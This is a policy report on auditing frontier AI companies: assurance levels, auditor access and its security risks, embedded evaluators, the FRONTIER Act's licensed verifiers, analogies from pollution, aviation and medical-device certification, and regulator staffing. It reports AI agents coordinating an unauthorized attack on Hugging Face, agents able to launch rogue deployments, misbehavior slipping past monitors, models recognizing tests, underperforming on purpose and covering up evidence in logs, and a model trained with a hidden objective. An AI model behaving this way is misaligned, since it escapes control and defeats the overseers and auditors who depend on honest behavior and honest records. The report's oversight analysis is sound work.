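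In January 2026, AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. The paper's guess was that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. AAL-4 must work even if the company actively tries to deceive the auditors, because governments might one day use it to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

The main technical gap is compute accounting, which tracks how a company has used its chips so that it cannot hide a training run. At AAL-4, this would depend on attestation by the chips, and inspectors would destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Physical attacks on attestation are a problem here, as they are under export controls.

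### What each kind of access risks

Giving an auditor deep access also gives attackers another way into the company. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the London defense think tank RUSI with Google's support, gathered 39 experts to identify the risks. They distinguish black-box access (sending prompts and reading answers), grey-box access (seeing some of the model's internal values) and white-box access (seeing the weights, training data and development documents).

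The seven risk categories are theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that persists after the work ends. The table applies them more loosely to five arrangements that auditors request.

| Access | What the auditor can learn | Main security cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public interface | How the model behaves for customers | Small, though a very large number of answers could help someone build an imitation |
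| Model without safeguards | What it could do if the filters failed | A thief who steals the login gets an unfiltered model |
| Internal records | How the company ran its tests and made decisions | Leaks of trade secrets or of unfixed weaknesses |
| Staff interviews | How people work in practice | Employees may reveal more than they intended |
| Permanent presence | Decisions as they happen, and leads nobody planned to follow | Accounts and devices that stay open for months, with more chances to steal or misuse them |

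Stolen credentials are a practical concern. METR, the nonprofit that reviewed the Hugging Face attack, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later probed its public systems. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A key to an unreleased model with its filters off would have been much more valuable to the attackers.

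Companies can lower these risks by having auditors work on company laptops in company offices, or by showing the most sensitive material to only part of the team. The auditor's questions should also be protected, because a developer that sees them can train its next model on them. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried a system that hides each side's secrets from the other inside a protected area of an Nvidia H100, though Brundage and colleagues note that the trial used only small models that were not in commercial use.

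Companies can also use security as an excuse to refuse access. To address this, the paper borrows a principle from financial auditing that if a company withholds evidence without a good reason, the auditor should count that against it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

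Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

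Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow studies and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture.

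OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named four organizations. Most of the details below come from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. "Alignment" here means whether a model does what its developer intends.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
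| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with offices, company hardware and roughly the systems that Anthropic's own risk assessors use | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; selected models, some unreleased; training data; records of flagged behavior | OpenAI chooses which staff it can interview and may withhold information |
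| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | "Agreed access", which OpenAI has not defined | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, at least one internal; selected tests and documents | No publication of results on internal-only models |
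| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training | "Deep access", also undefined | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish findings |

OpenAI's program falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the access. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

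In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators and finds it plausible that the program meets OpenAI's weaker commitment under the White House Accord. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, though the magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI.

The limit on what Transluce can publish may matter more than the missing Slack messages. If Transluce found that an internal model was prone to attacks like the one on Hugging Face, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but could not publish the result. It will publicly list the access requests that OpenAI rejects, so readers will at least know where the audit has gaps.

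### What outside assessors have found

METR has done much of the published work that goes beyond model testing. Its list of updates and its *Featured Research* together show 12 outside assessments between October 2025 and early November 2026. The table lists seven of them, along with the tests Anthropic and OpenAI ran on each other's models, which PYMNTS describes in *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*.

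| Published | Assessor and subject | Access and time | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI, each other's public models | Some outer safeguards relaxed | Anthropic saw "concerning behavior" in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, mainly around misuse; Claude 4 models did less well against jailbreaks |
| October 2025 | METR, Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by its models | Unredacted report, draft internal review, written answers, interviews | Agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk |
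| March 2026 | METR, Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Two versions of the report, unredacted | Low risk, with some disagreements about the evidence |
| March 2026 | METR, Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents | One person, three weeks | Several new vulnerabilities |
| May 2026 | METR, Anthropic's report on AI that automates AI research | Redacted passages, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | The report did not adequately support its conclusion |
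| May 2026 | METR, agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Non-public information, February to March | Agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but not highly robust ones |
| August 2026 | METR and Redwood Research, the Hugging Face attack | Three people, six days on site | Hundreds of agents had worked together on the attack |
| October 2026 | METR and Redwood Research, OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents | Two people, three weeks | A number of new vulnerabilities |

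The two monitoring studies are the easiest to interpret. Testers tried to get misbehavior past the software that monitors a company's agents, and some attempts succeeded. Each vulnerability is a specific fault that the company can fix and the tester can retest.

The May review of Anthropic's research report assessed the report's argument. METR (2026) found that a staff survey on how employees used the model provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. METR also found that Anthropic had paid too little attention to the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the redacted passages and answers to questions that METR received. These let METR examine more of the argument than the public could, but did not let it collect better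 data.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closest to an audit of internal use across the industry. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start a small rogue deployment, in which a group of agents runs without their company's permission. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the following months. The report came out on May 19, about eight weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That attack happened during a hacking test, so it wasn't quite the event METR had described, but it showed agents coordinating without permission on a large scale.

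The review of the attack shows how limited an investigation can be even when a company cooperates. OpenAI first gave the three researchers two days on site and later invited them back twice. If they had read all 70,000 messages and files there, working eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds for each. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, described the agents' output as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The review also covered only one incident, while California's Attorney General alleges in a lawsuit filed in November that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents at OpenAI that showed a loss of control.

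### Who decides how deep to look

The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, supports outside assessment "where appropriate". It says this work complements internal safety teams, who know their systems best, and that developers should choose the timing and depth most likely to produce useful results. It notes that rerunning tests is expensive, can expose trade secrets and never gives identical results, because a model's answers vary. For a model far from any dangerous threshold, a targeted check of the developer's own tests may be enough.

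That last argument is partly circular, because the developer's own tests usually establish how far the model is from the threshold. If those tests are too weak, a dangerous model will get the lightest outside check.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and examine the whole company, so that developers are not "grading their own homework". Some of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would gain work from such a system, but their case for a wider scope is good. An accurate audit of a public product can still miss an internal model with fewer controls, or a poorly guarded server that holds the weights.

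### Why a clean audit can still be wrong

Models that recognize a test, as GPT-6 Astra did, can mislead auditors too. METR raised the same concern about Anthropic's evidence in its review of Opus 4.6, according to a machine-written summary by PulseAugur. Auditors with access to a model's internals can look for signs that it is underperforming on purpose, which is one reason AAL-2 calls for more than API access. Logs may also be unreliable, since METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior. An auditor who relies on logs should first find out whether the agents could have edited them.

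Audit results can also go out of date when a developer changes a filter or adds a tool. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring live settings automatically. Current practice is slower. METR published its review of the research section in Anthropic's August risk report on November 5, more than six weeks after Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

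Audits also have no agreed pass mark. The Forum acknowledges that without technical standards, assessors design their tests differently and outsiders struggle to compare the results. METR concluded in May that Anthropic's argument was inadequate, but no rule defined how good the argument had to be or what Anthropic had to do next. If a law requires an audit but sets no pass mark, the auditor decides what is good enough, and the developer may have chosen that auditor.

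## Who licenses, pays and checks the auditors

A developer that hires its own auditor can also replace it, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to overlook problems. A developer that expects trouble would also want to look for a lenient auditor. Concern for their reputation keeps many auditors honest, but only if somebody eventually finds out whether their reports were right. A regulator without its own experts may be unable to tell a careful report from a lenient one.

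### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this comes from factories. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, published in 2013, describe a two-year field experiment with 473 of these plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

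1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, so a plant couldn't withhold payment after a bad report.
3. They sent independent engineers to repeat some of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% actually did. A suspicious number of the reported readings fell just below the limit.

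Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also reduced pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. This modest drop came mostly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones cannot explain the whole difference.

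The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the treated plants got all of them. Gujarat made random assignment part of its official scheme in 2015.

### From smokestacks to AI models

The basic finding probably applies to AI, since evaluators also need income and repeat business. The remedy is harder to copy because repeated AI tests rarely give exactly the same result and audits have no agreed pass mark, whereas an engineer can measure a smokestack again the next day and compare the result with a legal limit. The effect on emissions also depended on a regulator that could punish violators, which few AI authorities can do yet.

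Random assignment works best with many companies and many interchangeable auditors. Only a few organizations can test frontier models, and they specialize, so random assignment could waste a biosecurity group's time on studying whether agents deceive their developer.

Re-checks, on the other hand, are easier with few companies. Suppose an evaluator expects to lose a $1 million contract if it writes a harsh report. The regulator repeats one audit in five, and a repeat exposes a false report half the time, so a lenient evaluator has a 10% chance of getting caught. On money alone, honesty pays only if getting caught costs the evaluator more than $10 million. For an evaluator with four such contracts a year, that is two and a half years of income. If the regulator repeated every audit, the figure would fall to $2 million. Gujarat could not constantly re-measure every plant, but a government could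 afford to repeat the main tests at five or six AI companies.

Evaluators depend on developers for more than money. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has accepted free model access and computing credits. An evaluator's staff may also hope to work for a developer one day. Central payment would not remove either dependence.

### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

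The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, creates two kinds of outside checker. Large developers would hire an auditor each year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The very largest would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO), which judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. The IVO system would work like this:

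1. **Application.** The organization sends the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a plan. It covers the tests it will use, how it will keep them up to date, how it will handle deficiencies, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors.
2. **License.** The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of its plan is adequate. Expert panels can advise on this.
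3. **Hiring.** The developer retains an IVO and gives it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The IVO must disclose any important limits on its access.
4. **Report.** At least every six months, the IVO sends its findings to Commerce and the developer simultaneously, so the developer can't get them softened first.
5. **Response.** The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do. The IVO then has seven days to say whether that is enough, and Commerce gets the answer within 30 days of the original report.
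6. **Referral.** If the IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then consider an emergency order.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if its plan was misleading, it seriously departed from the plan, it lost its independence, it broke its other duties, or new technology made its methods obsolete. An IVO would also lose its license for verifying a model that turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make.

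That exception gives IVOs a reason to be strict, since flagging a doubtful safeguard protects their license. But they also have to keep the client. Which motive is stronger would depend on how often Commerce discovers failures. Catastrophes are rare, so a poor IVO could go years without an event that exposes it.

The bill lets Commerce order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, much like the repeat measurements in Gujarat. Commerce could presumably choose a different IVO for this, although the bill doesn't require it to.

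Several other provisions weaken the scheme:

- The standard is vague. Safeguards are "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so an assessor whom the developer pays has to estimate how valuable the developer's product is.
- The developer must answer the IVO's recommendations, but section 5 doesn't plainly require it to carry them out. Commerce could make some corrections mandatory by regulation, but the section's fines are for violations of listed duties such as reporting and access.
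- The bill bars large developers from tying a compliance auditor's pay to its findings and from holding a financial interest in the auditor. It leaves the equivalent rules for IVOs to Commerce.
- IVOs would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.
- The duty to retain an IVO starts up to a year after Commerce licenses the first one with room for a client. If nobody qualifies, it never starts.

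The immunity is practical because few nonprofits could insure themselves against a billion-dollar claim, but it makes losing the license the main penalty for careless work. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, praises the bill for making verifiers compete and for letting the government revoke their licenses. But it also sees a gap between a critical report and an emergency order, and wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

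### If the government assigns the evaluator

Representative Trahan's November revision would have the government assign evaluators rather than let developers choose them. The proposal is still an outline, and Lau and colleagues report that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not endorsed the changes. They also cite Politico's reporting that the revision adds audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

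Assigning evaluators to developers would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one, and evaluators would no longer need to please a developer to get the next job. Assignment alone would not settle who pays, and if the developer still negotiated the fee, it could offer too little for a thorough job. A fixed fee paid through a public account would prevent that.

Assignment also gives officials more power over developers. An administration in a dispute with one company could send it the harshest evaluator and give a favored competitor the mildest. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, developers would have good reason to worry about this. Commerce could reduce the risk by drawing at random from the two or three evaluators qualified for each subject and fixing the length of each assignment in advance. The developer could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest, but not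 to one it found too strict.

### State bills and the White House accord

Illinois acted before Congress with SB 315, which Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes as the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models. The law puts this duty on developers, so they presumably have to find and pay an auditor themselves.

Two California bills from 2025 dealt with AI auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers that chose certification would have gained a defense against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. AB 1405 would make auditors enroll with a state agency before doing any AI audit that state law requires, though enrollment wouldn't show that they were competent. It would also let people report auditors' misconduct.

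The White House accord of September 2026 is the lightest of these schemes. It calls for each company to have internal standards, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court.

| Scheme | Who selects and pays | Who accredits | Who sees the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Developer | Nobody, though the auditor needs "demonstrated competence" | The public and officials get a redacted copy |
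| FRONTIER Act, IVO (July text) | Developer | Commerce Department | Commerce and the developer get it in full, the public with redactions |
| SB 813, as introduced | Developer, if it opts in | Attorney General | The certifying body, which reports yearly to the state |
| AB 1405 | The audited company | Nobody; a state agency keeps a register | The audited company |
| White House accord | Developer | Nobody | No authority can demand it |

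The accord's deadline for hiring auditors comes a month before its deadline for minimum internal standards, so auditors may start work before their clients have settled the standards to be used in the audit.

### Private regulators

Some proposals would have private firms regulate AI companies as well as audit them. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy regulation from one of these firms, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would revoke the license of any firm whose clients missed the targets.

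A private regulator can change a test quickly because it doesn't have to wait for a legislature. But its success is again hard to measure. A government can compare regulators of self-driving cars within a year by counting accidents. Engineered pandemics are too rare for that kind of comparison, so until something goes wrong, the cheapest and most lenient AI regulator will look as good as the best one.

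*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which government-authorized private bodies would certify that developers meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort suits (claims for damages) over customers' misuse of their models. Ball argues that central regulators adapt too slowly and that nobody yet knows which approach works, so several bodies should try different ones. He was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote the paper.

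Under an opt-in system, a reckless developer can stay out and accept the risk of lawsuits. If the reward for opting in is a certificate that blocks claims by people injured by a customer's misuse, those people lose a remedy when the certifier makes a mistake. Ball includes safeguards against a "race to the bottom", but these depend on a public authority noticing when a certifier has lowered its standards.

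On July 14, 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis proposed a single standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He starts from the view that AI matching all the brain's cognitive abilities is probably only a few years away. He modeled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded organization that oversees American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

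The body would decide which models count as frontier models by their benchmark scores, not their training compute. Leading AI companies would fund it, and its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* reports that developers would share models with the body 30 days before release, and that once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

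Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's approach with Dario Amodei's plan for a federal agency that could block a release from the first day. Hassabis's approach gives the tests time to mature, but companies could ignore the rules in the meantime.

FINRA is an imperfect model for AI. It oversees more than 3,000 firms, which means few of them can threaten its budget. An AI body might depend on five or six companies, and if one left during the voluntary phase, the body could lose a large share of its funding. A compulsory levy would solve that problem, but independent board members wouldn't.

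The proposed body also lacks a legal basis. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reports that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations and oversee them. It cites a Bloomberg report that the SEC would supervise the new body. That would solve the legal problem, but the SEC specializes in securities. For another agency to do the job, Congress would have to give it the same authority.

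Courts also limit what a private regulator can do alone. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because expulsion would have put the firm out of business. A private AI body that kept a model off the market could expect a similar challenge. A government official would probably have to review each refusal, and that official would need to understand the tests.

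### Delegation at Boeing

The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do certification work on its behalf. Boeing paid the roughly 1,500 employees in its unit that did this work, and an FAA office with fewer than 50 people oversaw them. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

Both fatal 737 MAX crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down automatically. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development and let it act on readings from a single sensor. False readings activated it on both flights.

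The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the MCAS software to independently assess Boeing's work on it. Different groups had received fragments of information about the software. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the people who act on its behalf and by forbidding manufacturers to interfere with them.

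An IVO would be more independent of its client than Boeing's employees were of Boeing, so the case doesn't show that outside verifiers would fail in the same way. It is more relevant to developers' control over what verifiers know. An AI company could expand an agent's permissions after an assessment, just as Boeing expanded what MCAS could do. The FRONTIER Act gives an IVO seven days to report after it determines that a change has invalidated its findings, but the IVO can't make that determination unless it learns of the change.

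### Certified breast implants

The European certification of implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) is a closer parallel to the IVO system. European law let medical device manufacturers choose and pay a "notified body", a private certifier that a member state had designated. Dozens of these certifiers competed, and a certificate from any one was valid across the EU. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland of Germany.

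PIP had approval to fill its implants with medical-grade silicone gel but filled many with cheaper industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It didn't test the implants or examine the business records, which could have shown what silicone PIP was buying. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants.

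TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it and that its job was to review the company's quality system. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies, as these certifiers are called, had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The EU changed the law that year, and certifiers must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

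The case doesn't prove that PIP picked TÜV Rheinland because it was lenient. A certifier assigned and paid by the government could have made the same eight visits and missed the same fraud. An independent auditor has a reason to report what it finds, but it also needs the power and the duty to look where the company doesn't expect it to. The FRONTIER Act gives IVOs broad access "upon request" but doesn't mention unannounced inspections. Commerce could add them when it sets minimum requirements for assessments.

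### Checking the checkers

Delegation saves a government from testing every model itself, but some of the remaining work is just as technical. Before Commerce licenses an IVO, its officials must be able to tell whether the applicant's biological tests are too easy. When a 72-hour referral arrives, officials must judge whether the danger is real, possibly while the developer insists that the IVO has misread its own results.

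Commerce could also test the verifiers directly. American regulators require medical laboratories to analyze samples whose contents the examiners already know, and Commerce could similarly give verifiers a model with a planted flaw. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model as an ordinary customer would, did not.

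Commerce could give applicants for an IVO license a similar problem and repeat the exercise each year with a new model. It would need staff who can plant a flaw that is hard but possible to find, and who can recognize when a verifier got the right answer by luck.

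## Staff and expertise

Commerce can plant a flaw in a model to test the verifiers only if it employs people who know how to train models. For its other duties, it needs people from other professions, including inspectors who can recognize a rack of empty server cases and lawyers who can defend an emergency order in court.

### From tasks to skills

| Task | Skill | What outsiders can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
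| Decide whether a test of a model was strong enough | Machine-learning evaluation | Run the tests, but not choose them or have the last word on the results |
| Judge whether a result on hacking or pathogens is dangerous | Cyber and biological security | Most of it, on short contracts or on loan from other agencies |
| Check attestation reports, chip locations and the protection of weights | Hardware and security engineering | Laboratory work, such as opening a chip to look for tampering |
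| Write information requests and orders, and defend them | Law | Argue the case in court |
| Reconstruct an incident from logs and interviews | Investigation and digital forensics | Analyze the logs |
| Estimate what a delay costs or whether a fine would deter | Economics | Nearly all of it |

An authority can safely outsource work whose quality it can check. For example, it could hire a biosecurity laboratory for three months, but it would need at least one biologist on staff to write the contract and notice if the laboratory's test is too easy.

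Other work has to stay in-house for legal or security reasons. Only an official can order a model off the market, and an authority shouldn't share a list of unfixed weaknesses with several contractors. The contractors may also be working for the developers. Christoph warns that the pool of independent evaluators who can assess frontier models is even smaller than the AI Office's own staff, and OpenAI and Anthropic now draw on the same pool.

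These specialists can't stand in for one another, so an authority that wants cover when someone is on leave needs two people in each of the six fields, or 12 in total, before it reviews any models.

### How many people the reviews take

Suppose 12 developers each make four major releases a year, and the authority spends 30 person-weeks on each one, for example five people for six weeks:

12 × 4 × 30 = 1,440 person-weeks

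An employee works about 44 weeks a year after holidays, training and sickness, so the reviews take 1,440 / 44 ≈ 33 full-time staff.

The 30 person-weeks are a guess, but METR's work gives some idea of the range. Its three-week studies of how Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their agents took three and six person-weeks, and each covered a single safeguard. METR has also placed six people inside Anthropic, which amounts to 264 person-weeks a year. Placing six people at each of the 12 developers would take 72 people.

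| Assumption | Developers | Releases each | Person-weeks per review | Total person-weeks | Full-time staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 12 | 4 | 30 | 1,440 | 33 |
| Only the leading developers | 6 | 4 | 30 | 720 | 16 |
| Short check of the developer's own tests | 12 | 4 | 10 | 480 | 11 |
| Twice as many releases | 12 | 8 | 30 | 2,880 | 65 |
| Twice as many releases and reviews twice as long | 12 | 8 | 60 | 5,760 | 131 |

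Reviews will probably get longer as developers sell more agents. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, explains in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that testers used to check only the end result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can do that and still make a serious mistake along the way, so testers now have to check every step.

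The yearly average also hides peaks in workload. Forty-eight reviews a year average four a month, but if eight releases fall in the same month, the authority would need 60 people to review them in four weeks. A staff of 33 would take more than seven weeks and miss a 30-day licensing deadline.

The staff counted so far do not cover incidents or investigations. A desk that can take urgent reports at any hour needs about five people, because a week has 168 hours. Two investigations that each occupy five people for a year add another ten. This brings the starting case to 48 staff, not counting managers and the people who write the rules.

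### Who is there now

Some of the published staff counts cover people already in post, while others cover budgeted positions. The European figures below come from Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives the British count. The figures for US export controls come from July testimony to Congress by the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, Kessler (2026), and from Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*.

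| Authority | Date | Staff | Planned or requested | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Office, total | June 2026 | Over 140 | | Pisonero Hernández |
| EU AI Office, safety unit | June 2026 | Over 40 | | Pisonero Hernández |
| EU AI Office, safety unit | July 2026 | 36 | | Stan |
| EU AI Office, safety and compliance units together | August 2026 | 71 | About 40 more posts during 2027 | Politis |
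| UK AISI | August 2025 | About 250, of whom about 90 technical | | Transformer |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, enforcement | July 2026 | 299 positions | 669 in fiscal 2027 | Kessler |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, enforcement officers abroad | July 2026 | 25 | 65 in fiscal 2027 | Kessler |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, total | Fiscal 2027 | | 1,077 positions | Mondaq |

CAISI is not in the table because the Associated Press, which calls it "tiny", gives no headcount. CAISI's $10 million a year would pay for about 40 people at a full cost of $250,000 each, with nothing left for computing. It may also borrow staff from other agencies.

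The AI Office's total includes people who promote the use of AI and support research. The 71 work in the two units that matter most for supervision, one for regulation and compliance and the other for the risks of the most advanced models. If 36 of them are in the safety unit, the compliance unit has about 35. It is unclear why the Commission counted over 40 in the safety unit in June. Some may have left, or temporary staff may be counted differently in the two figures. The "more than 125" on the European Commission's *European AI Office* page matches the total that Transformer gave in autumn 2025, so it is probably an older count.

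On July 31, the Associated Press's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Office was expanding by 38 people. These are probably the same posts as the roughly 40 that Politis expects to open in 2027. If the Commission fills them all and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people.

The research group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had already asked for at least 200 in the two units. The 111 staff would be 69% of Pour Demain's target, but the gap is wider than that because the compliance unit has duties beyond general-purpose models. This year's amendments to the AI Act also made the Office responsible for products that a company builds on its own model and for AI inside very large online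 platforms.

In the workload example, the safety unit's 36 people could just about manage the starting case if they did nothing else. Pour Demain's target of 160 would cover the workload in the last row and leave 29 people for investigations. That is reasonable for a regulator that expects more frequent releases and deeper reviews, but generous for one that mostly reads documents.

The Office also has to choose which companies to focus on. According to Mondaq, its first requests for information went to some of the leading developers and to more than 30 other companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of the research group SaferAI argues that regulators should concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center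 for Democracy and Technology warns in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* against devoting all resources to cybersecurity and loss of control.

The conflict may be smaller than it sounds. If each of the 30 replies takes two person-weeks to read, reading them all takes as much staff time as two model reviews. The Office has enough staff for that unless many of the replies lead to investigations.

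UK AISI has by far the largest technical team in the table. It assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, or roughly 15 a year, compared with 48 in the workload example. It also does research and can choose what to test, so the comparison is a poor measure of how fast it works. But a regulator that has to review every major release can't assume that 90 technical staff would be plenty.

### Export-control officers

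Kessler told Congress that his enforcement staff have more cases and leads than they can handle. In fiscal 2025 the Bureau made 1,840 checks on how buyers in 73 countries were using American goods, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Officers stationed abroad made about 88% of them, an average of about 65 each if all 25 officers were in post that year. The officers have to check everything from drone parts to AI chips.

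The Chip Security Act would add to the officers' workload, because someone has to find out why a chip has stopped responding. If 500 such cases a year needed a visit, each of the 25 officers would make 20 more visits a year, an increase of about 30%. With 65 officers, each would make about eight more.

The Bureau's request for fiscal 2027 includes 290 special agents, 57 analysts and 38 engineers who would serve as expert witnesses in prosecutions. A year earlier, BIS (2025) asked for 226 more enforcement positions and 19 for engineers. Mondaq points out that the new request doesn't mention the backlog of export license applications. More agents would help catch smugglers, but a company that wants to ship chips to a data center in Malaysia could still wait just as long for a license.

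### National authorities in the EU

The AI Act required each EU member state to designate two kinds of authority by August 2, 2025. A notifying authority approves the private bodies that assess high-risk AI products. A market surveillance authority checks products on the market and serves as the country's contact point.

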